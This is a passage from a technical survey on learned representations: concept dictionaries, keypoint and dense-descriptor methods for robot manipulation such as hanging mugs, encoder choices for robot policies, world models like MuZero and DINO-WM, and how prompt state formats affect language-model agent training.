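A dictionary is fitted to a set of images rather than to a task, and the choice of images affects which concepts get an entry. Klotz and colleagues found no usable entry for purple underparts, which very few birds in their data have. For orange upperparts, the best entries responded to orange plumage anywhere on the bird. A biologist who needed to detect either trait would have to return to the original features and train a probe. Song and colleagues state a similar limit for their prototypes, which can't represent a heartbeat pattern that was missing from the pretraining recordings.

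For concepts that are common in the data, the same entries can serve more than one task. When Song and colleagues assigned their prototypes separately on three ECG datasets, the algorithm chose the same prototypes for the same diagnosis far more often than chance would predict. For one prototype it chose for a fault in the heart's electrical conduction, the closest match among the unlabelled recordings showed the typical signs of that fault. The prototype already represented this pattern before anyone supplied labels, which served only to identify it.

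Their experiments on sound were less favourable. With frozen prototypes, pretraining without labels gave 72.3% accuracy at recognising city noises, while pretraining on labelled sounds gave 78.3%. Nine of the ten city noises were also among the pretraining labels, so the label-trained prototypes had already been fitted to almost the same task.

Even where suitable entries exist, a new task needs its own labels to determine their weights, or to decide which prototypes belong to which diagnosis. The theorem by Zheng and colleagues likewise separates only the variables of tasks the method has observed. An engineer can therefore prepare only a shared vocabulary for describing readouts in advance. This vocabulary is most useful when several tasks run on one encoder, because a person who has checked an entry's meaning once can recognise it in every readout that uses it. For a single known task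 with enough labels, a linear probe on the original features is simpler and usually at least as accurate, and the dictionary helps explain what the probe relies on.

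## Which representation should a robot or software agent act on?

A robot that hangs a mug on a rack needs the handle's position, often to within a centimetre, but it can ignore the mug's colour. Its designers can have it compute that position explicitly, or they can give it general features and train a policy, the part that chooses actions, to extract the relevant information. The choice affects how much a person has to specify for each task and how well the robot works with unfamiliar mugs.

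### Three ways to represent a mug

The standard method for handling a known object uses its pose, meaning its position and orientation. For example, someone gives the robot a 3D template of a mug and the pose the mug should have on a rack. The robot estimates the mug's current pose and works out the movement needed to reach the target pose. An engineer can check each of the pose's six numbers against the scene.

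*kPAM* (Manuelli, Gao and colleagues, 2019) explains why a target pose for hanging one mug on a peg fails with a different mug. Suppose the centre of the handle is 6 cm from the mug's axis on the template but 4 cm on a smaller mug. If the robot puts the smaller mug in exactly the target pose, the handle ends up 2 cm from the peg. The pose estimate was correct, but a pose doesn't include the distance from the axis to the handle. Adding the mug's overall size isn't enough, because mugs of the same size can have different handles.

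kPAM replaces the pose with a few keypoints, which are 3D positions of named parts. For this task they are the centres of the mug's top, bottom and handle. If *p* is a detected position, *q* its target and *T* the movement, the robot looks for the *T* that minimises

‖*T p*_top − *q*_top‖² + ‖*T p*_bottom − *q*_bottom‖², subject to *T p*_handle = *q*_handle.

The constraint puts the handle on the peg whatever the mug's size, and the other two terms keep the rest of the mug roughly in place. A person has to choose the keypoints, write the costs and constraints, and label examples for the keypoint detector. Labelling 117 scenes took less than four hours. Each scene was a 3D reconstruction seen from many camera positions, so the work produced over 100,000 labelled images.

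The robot tried to hang 30 new mugs, five times each. It succeeded every time with regular-sized mugs, but only half the time with five small mugs, whose handles were less than 2 cm high or wide. The training data contained no mugs that small, and the combined error from detection, grasping and movement could be no more than 1 to 1.5 cm. Keypoints make some failures easy to diagnose. When the robot placed one mug upside down on a shelf, the engineers found that the detector had swapped the mug's top and bottom in a view that hid the handle.

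*KETO* (Qin, Fang and colleagues, 2019) avoids labelling by having a simulated robot learn keypoints through trial and error. For a task such as hammering, a network proposes keypoints that specify where to grip a tool, which part should touch the target, and the direction of the force. Successful attempts become training examples. The robot learns a separate set of keypoints for each task, so a new task requires new trials.

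With dense descriptors, people can wait until after training to choose which points the robot acts on. In *Dense Object Nets* (Florence, Manuelli and Tedrake, 2018), a network assigns each pixel a vector, called a descriptor. The robot moves a camera around an object and reconstructs it in 3D to find which pixels in two images show the same physical point. For two descriptors a distance *D* apart, the loss is *D*² if their pixels match and max(0, *M* − *D*)² otherwise, which pushes non-matching descriptors at least *M* apart. Training takes about 20 minutes and needs no human labels.

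A person specifies a grasp by clicking one pixel in a reference image, and the robot finds the pixel in a new image whose descriptor is closest to that of the clicked pixel. An engineer can inspect the matched pixel and the distance between the two descriptors, but their components have no names. Descriptors trained on six hats also worked on new hats, including one in a colour absent from training. They did not match corresponding points on two humanlike toys, because the toys' shapes differed too much.

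Designers have to decide whether the tips of two different shoes should count as the same point. Florence and colleagues found that descriptors for similar objects converged by default, so one click could specify a grasp for a whole class of objects. Adding a loss term kept the descriptors for different objects separate, which let the robot pick one particular shoe from a pile.

### Three objections to dense descriptors

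Choosing where to grip a mug doesn't determine how it should hang. All three creators of Dense Object Nets also worked on kPAM, where they and Gao gave three reasons to prefer keypoints:

- An image of descriptors covers only visible surfaces, so representing the whole object would take extra layers for the hidden ones.
- A few chosen keypoints may be easier to match between objects whose shapes differ in basic structure.
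- Matching points doesn't fully define a task, because someone still has to specify that the handle goes on the peg.

*Neural Descriptor Fields* (Simeonov, Du et al., 2021) largely answered the objections about hidden surfaces and defining the task. Its network takes a partial 3D scan of an object and any position in space, and learns to predict whether that position is inside the object. The activations of the network's layers then serve as a descriptor of the position, which can be hidden from the cameras or in empty space, such as the opening of a handle.

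A person defines the task by demonstrating it about ten times. The system scatters query points around the peg and records their descriptors relative to the demonstrated mug. For a new mug, it searches for the placement of the points that best reproduces those descriptors, which gives the peg's position relative to the mug.

In simulation, this method picked up and hung 88% of unseen upright mugs, compared with 45% for a system based on Dense Object Nets. Most of the difference came from placing the mug (92% against 50%) rather than grasping it (96% against 91%). When the demonstrations used only upright mugs but the test mugs were in arbitrary poses, the success rates were 58% and 17%. This method's network guarantees that descriptors move and rotate with the object, while Dense Object Nets has to learn this from images. The methods also differ in their training task and camera inputs, so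 the results don't isolate the effect of using 3D descriptors.

Demonstrations also leave some choices about the task to the designer, such as the size of the region that contains the query points. Doubling that size lowered success from 88% to 42%, and halving it lowered success to 63%. The objection about differences in basic structure remains open, because Simeonov and colleagues tested only mugs, bowls and bottles and excluded shapes unsuited to the tasks.

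### Pretrained features or an encoder trained for control

Many robot policies use no hand-chosen keypoints and learn actions directly from images and demonstrations. Their encoders can start from random weights or from general pretrained ones, which designers can then freeze or fine-tune. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, compared these options while keeping the design of the action-choosing part fixed. They used LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks for a robot arm, with 50 trials per task. They also fitted a small probe to predict the demonstrated actions from the visual features, scored by the share of variance explained:

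| Encoder | Success | Action probe, *R*² |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 transformer, fine-tuned | 97.0% | 0.81 |
| DINOv2 transformer, frozen | 77.2% | 0.24 |
| Same transformer, random start | 78.1% | 0.59 |
| ResNet-34 from ImageNet labels, fine-tuned | 74.5% | 0.73 |
| ResNet-34, random start | 82.1% | 0.54 |

Frozen general features did no better on the control tasks than an encoder trained from scratch. Adapting general features gave the best result. For the ResNet, pretraining on ImageNet labels gave a worse starting point than random weights. Without a label-trained transformer for comparison, it's unclear how much of DINOv2's advantage comes from its training method. Each policy was trained only once, so the smaller gaps could be noise.

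The label-trained ResNet made actions more explicit than either randomly initialized encoder did, but its policy had the lowest success rate. This may be because the probe uses states from successful demonstrations, while a policy also has to recover from its own mistakes.

Discarding information helped when the instruction influenced what to keep. Chen and colleagues reduced the 256 patch vectors from each camera to 48, using the instruction to guide the selection, and the success rate rose from 83.2% to 97.0%. Most of the gain came from tasks in which the same scene could serve ten different goals. With a version of the information bottleneck that penalised information regardless of the instruction, the success rate fell to 75.9%.

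Other experiments give a less consistent ranking. In *CLASS* (2025), starting a ResNet-18 from ImageNet weights helped on all three tasks tested. Without those weights, performance fell by 64% on a pushing task with random colours. LIBERO's test scenes resemble its demonstrations, so robustness to changes in appearance may matter less there.

*Patch Policy* (2026) found that the most effective frozen encoders were DINOv2 and WebSSL, the family that includes Web-DINO. Both outperformed SigLIP 2, which is trained on captions. But in *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control* (2026), SigLIP 2 was the strongest existing encoder, with 43.4% success on six real tasks for dexterous hands. A new encoder reached 76% after pretraining to match images with actions, an objective specific to control but not to one task.

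*Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance* (2026) also found no single best encoder across benchmarks. But policies tended to succeed more often when their encoder's features better predicted the state of the environment. This correlation was strong, including after fine-tuning, so engineers could measure prediction accuracy first and train policies only for the most promising encoders.

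Very precise tasks show both the value of an explicit variable and the difficulty of measuring it. In *On the Utility of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Policy Learning*, Kim, Jayaraman and Posa (2026) had robots push a peg into a hole with as little as 3 mm of clearance, and a book into a gap 3.5 mm too narrow. The paper tested the effect of adding different features to a policy that otherwise learned from scratch. In simulation, DINOv2 didn't help with the book, and Theia, a robot encoder trained to imitate several general-purpose encoders, didn't help with either task. On a real robot, however, Theia significantly improved book insertion, perhaps because it had learned from real images.

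Kim and colleagues also tested maps of where the held object touched or nearly touched its surroundings. When these maps came from the simulator's true state, they were among the best additions in every simulated setting and the only one to beat the baseline at every peg clearance. Maps that a network estimated from depth images worked for the simulated book but not for the peg, which hides the surfaces it is about to touch. On the real robot, with 30 attempts per policy, the estimated maps gave no significant gain unless the policy also received an outline of the held object.

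### Models that predict rewards or features

Some agents plan with a learned model of their environment, which predicts the consequences of possible actions. MuZero, a system from DeepMind, learns a model that has to predict only three things: the next reward, the value (roughly, the total reward to expect from then on) and the actions that a search would favour. Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, give its loss for a model run *K* steps ahead as

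Σₖ (action lossₖ + value lossₖ + reward lossₖ), for *k* from 0 to *K*.

No term requires the model to predict what the agent will see. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains the underlying idea of value equivalence, in which two models are equivalent if they give the same values for a chosen set of policies and value functions. Enlarging the set leaves fewer models equivalent to the real environment, until only an exact model qualifies. Similarly, adding tasks to Meng and colleagues' family splits groups of equivalent inputs.

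If a robot earns a reward for hanging up any mug, its model can treat red and blue mugs as identical and still predict every value correctly. If the goal changes to hanging up only red mugs, the robot can't use that model to work out which ones to choose. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the opposite risk for a model that predicts images, which can be visually accurate but miss something that affects the reward. For example, a gap of a few pixels between the handle and the peg barely changes the image error but determines whether the mug falls.

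Anand and colleagues added self-supervised losses to MuZero, such as reconstructing future images. On 16 video games, both planning and self-supervision improved scores on new levels. MuZero also did well when a simulated robot arm had to reach new goal positions in a familiar task. But planning and self-supervision helped less when the reward functions were entirely new. General features may not be enough when the agent still has to learn new values and actions.

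Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, left rewards out of training altogether. They encode each camera image with a frozen DINOv2 and train a transformer, on recordings made in advance, to predict the next image's patch vectors from recent images and actions. A person sets a goal by supplying an image of the desired outcome. The planner samples many action sequences, predicts where each would lead, and repeatedly samples new ones close to the best. It is looking for the sequence that minimises

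‖*ẑ*_T − *z*_goal‖²,

the squared distance between the predicted final features and those of the goal image.

The same model can then be used for a new goal without retraining, which is the main attraction of separating knowledge of the environment from the task. On the hardest of six sets of simulated tasks, DINO-WM reached arbitrary goals with 45% more success on average than earlier models. Those models did not include MuZero, so the result doesn't directly compare feature prediction with value prediction. Goals also have to be expressible as an image, and the distance counts every difference from that image, so a lamp in the wrong place could affect the plan even if the person cares only about the mug.

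### What a language-model agent is shown

Designers of software agents must decide how much of the current state to include in a language model's prompt. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (Nie, Lan and colleagues, 2026) uses "state representation" to mean the description of the state in the prompt, rather than vectors inside the model. In the main experiment, an agent completes 16-step workflows that sort, filter and otherwise transform tables. At each step, it chooses between two actions and writes the corresponding tool call.

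The full view shows the contents of every table made so far. The compact view shows only the tables that the correct next action needs and lists the others by name. Nie and colleagues trained one adapter (a small set of additional weights) on each view for Qwen3-8B, an open language model. They then tested both adapters on the same 50 new workflows:

| Training view | Completed in full view | Completed in compact view |
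|---|---|---|
| Full | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Compact | 0 of 50 | 49 of 50 |

The full view contained everything the agent needed, and the adapter trained on it shows that the model could learn to use it. The other adapter chose correctly only when the state came in a particular format. With a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, three separately trained compact adapters each completed 50 workflows in the compact view and none in the full view.

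The compact view is still easier for a model without this training. Unadapted Qwen3-8B completed 16 of 20 workflows with it and none with the full view. But the compact view partly reveals the answer, because it shows exactly the tables that the correct action needs.

Nie and colleagues ran several controls to test whether this hint explains the failure to transfer. In one, they named the relevant tables in both views for a 1.7B adapter trained on four-step workflows. It completed 7 of 20 longer workflows in the full view and 19 of 20 in the compact view, so for this adapter the hint alone doesn't explain the gap. They also trained three adapters on a view that always showed the two newest tables, whatever the correct action was. These completed 38 to 44 of 50 workflows in that view but only 2 of 50 in the full view, so the failure doesn't require a filter based on the correct action.

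In the original workflows, an agent could often choose correctly by checking which action was possible. Another control made both actions possible and used one value in a table to determine which was right. The compact view again did not depend on the answer. Adapters trained on the compact view chose correctly for both versions of all 50 pairs of tasks when tested on that view, but for only 9 pairs when tested on the full view. In this control, adapters trained on the full view also did poorly, choosing correctly about half the time in that view. Filtering the state made the task easier to learn, but what the adapters learned did not transfer reliably to the full view.

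Nie and colleagues also started the 8B adapters from the same point, after four correct actions and one identical rejected call. The compact-trained adapter still completed 49 workflows in the compact view and none in the full view, so a different first error or a smaller remaining budget can't explain the gap. In other tests, longer prompts alone had little effect. One adapter still made every choice correctly when up to about 800 tokens of meaningless text were added to a table, and its accuracy fell only to 96.25% with about 1,200 tokens. None of the controls fully separates the effect of how much information is shown from the effect of its position or prominence in the prompt.

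The result may not extend to other kinds of task. In ScienceWorld, a simulated science environment, training a 27-billion-parameter model on compact states improved its choice of individual actions in both the full and compact views. Models trained on compact states completed 8 of 30 test runs in the full view and 6 of 30 in the compact view. Models trained on full states completed 7 in the full view and none in the compact view.

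Mixing the views during training did not solve this problem in a small trial. An adapter trained on equal numbers of full and compact examples completed all 10 workflows in the compact view but only 1 of 10 in the full view. Until a better remedy exists, designers who train an agent on filtered states have reason to keep the same filter when they deploy it and to test the agent separately on any other format it might receive.

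### Keypoints computed from general features

Robot designers can combine the two approaches by learning general features once and computing a few explicit numbers from them for each task. In *Self-Supervised Learning of Multi-Object Keypoints for Robotic Manipulation* (von Hartz, Chisari and colleagues, 2022), the encoder learns dense descriptors without labels and is then frozen. For each task, the researchers choose reference points on the relevant objects in one image, by hand or at random. In later images, the system finds the pixels whose descriptors are closest to those of the reference points. The policy receives the coordinates and depth of these pixels and the robot's joint angles or gripper pose, but not the image itself.

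They compared this with a convolutional network trained directly on the control task and with MONet, which learns to divide an image into parts and reconstruct them. The table gives success rates over 200 simulated attempts:

| Input to the policy | Close microwave | Lift lid off pan | Put phone on base | Put rubbish in bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image, encoder trained on the task | 61.5% | 31.5% | 42.0% | 24.5% |
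| MONet features | 78.5% | 87.5% | 37.5% | 57.0% |
| 3D keypoints from descriptors | 93.5% | 80.0% | 64.0% | 59.0% |
| True keypoints from the simulator | 87.5% | 99.0% | 72.0% | 88.5% |

The computed keypoints beat the task-trained encoder on all four tasks, with only 14 demonstrations for each of the first two and 140 for each of the others. The policy did 8 points worse with computed keypoints than with true ones on the phone task, and almost 30 points worse on the rubbish task, where the scene was more cluttered. These gaps suggest how much poor matching hurts the policy.

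This combination suits tasks in which demonstrations are scarce and a few positions determine the right action. A new task with the same objects needs new reference points and a new policy, but not a new encoder. When the action depends on detailed shape, the robot needs more than keypoints. For example, kPAM uses keypoints to specify where the mug should go but gives its grasp planner a dense 3D scan, because three points aren't enough to find a good grip. If the set of tasks is fixed and there are enough demonstrations, one can avoid choosing points by fine-tuning a general encoder, as Chen and colleagues did.

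Training even the shared encoder requires some knowledge of how the robot will use it. Von Hartz and colleagues found that descriptors worked badly in close-ups unless the unlabelled training images included similar views. The keypoints also remained noisier from the robot's wrist camera than from a fixed overhead camera.
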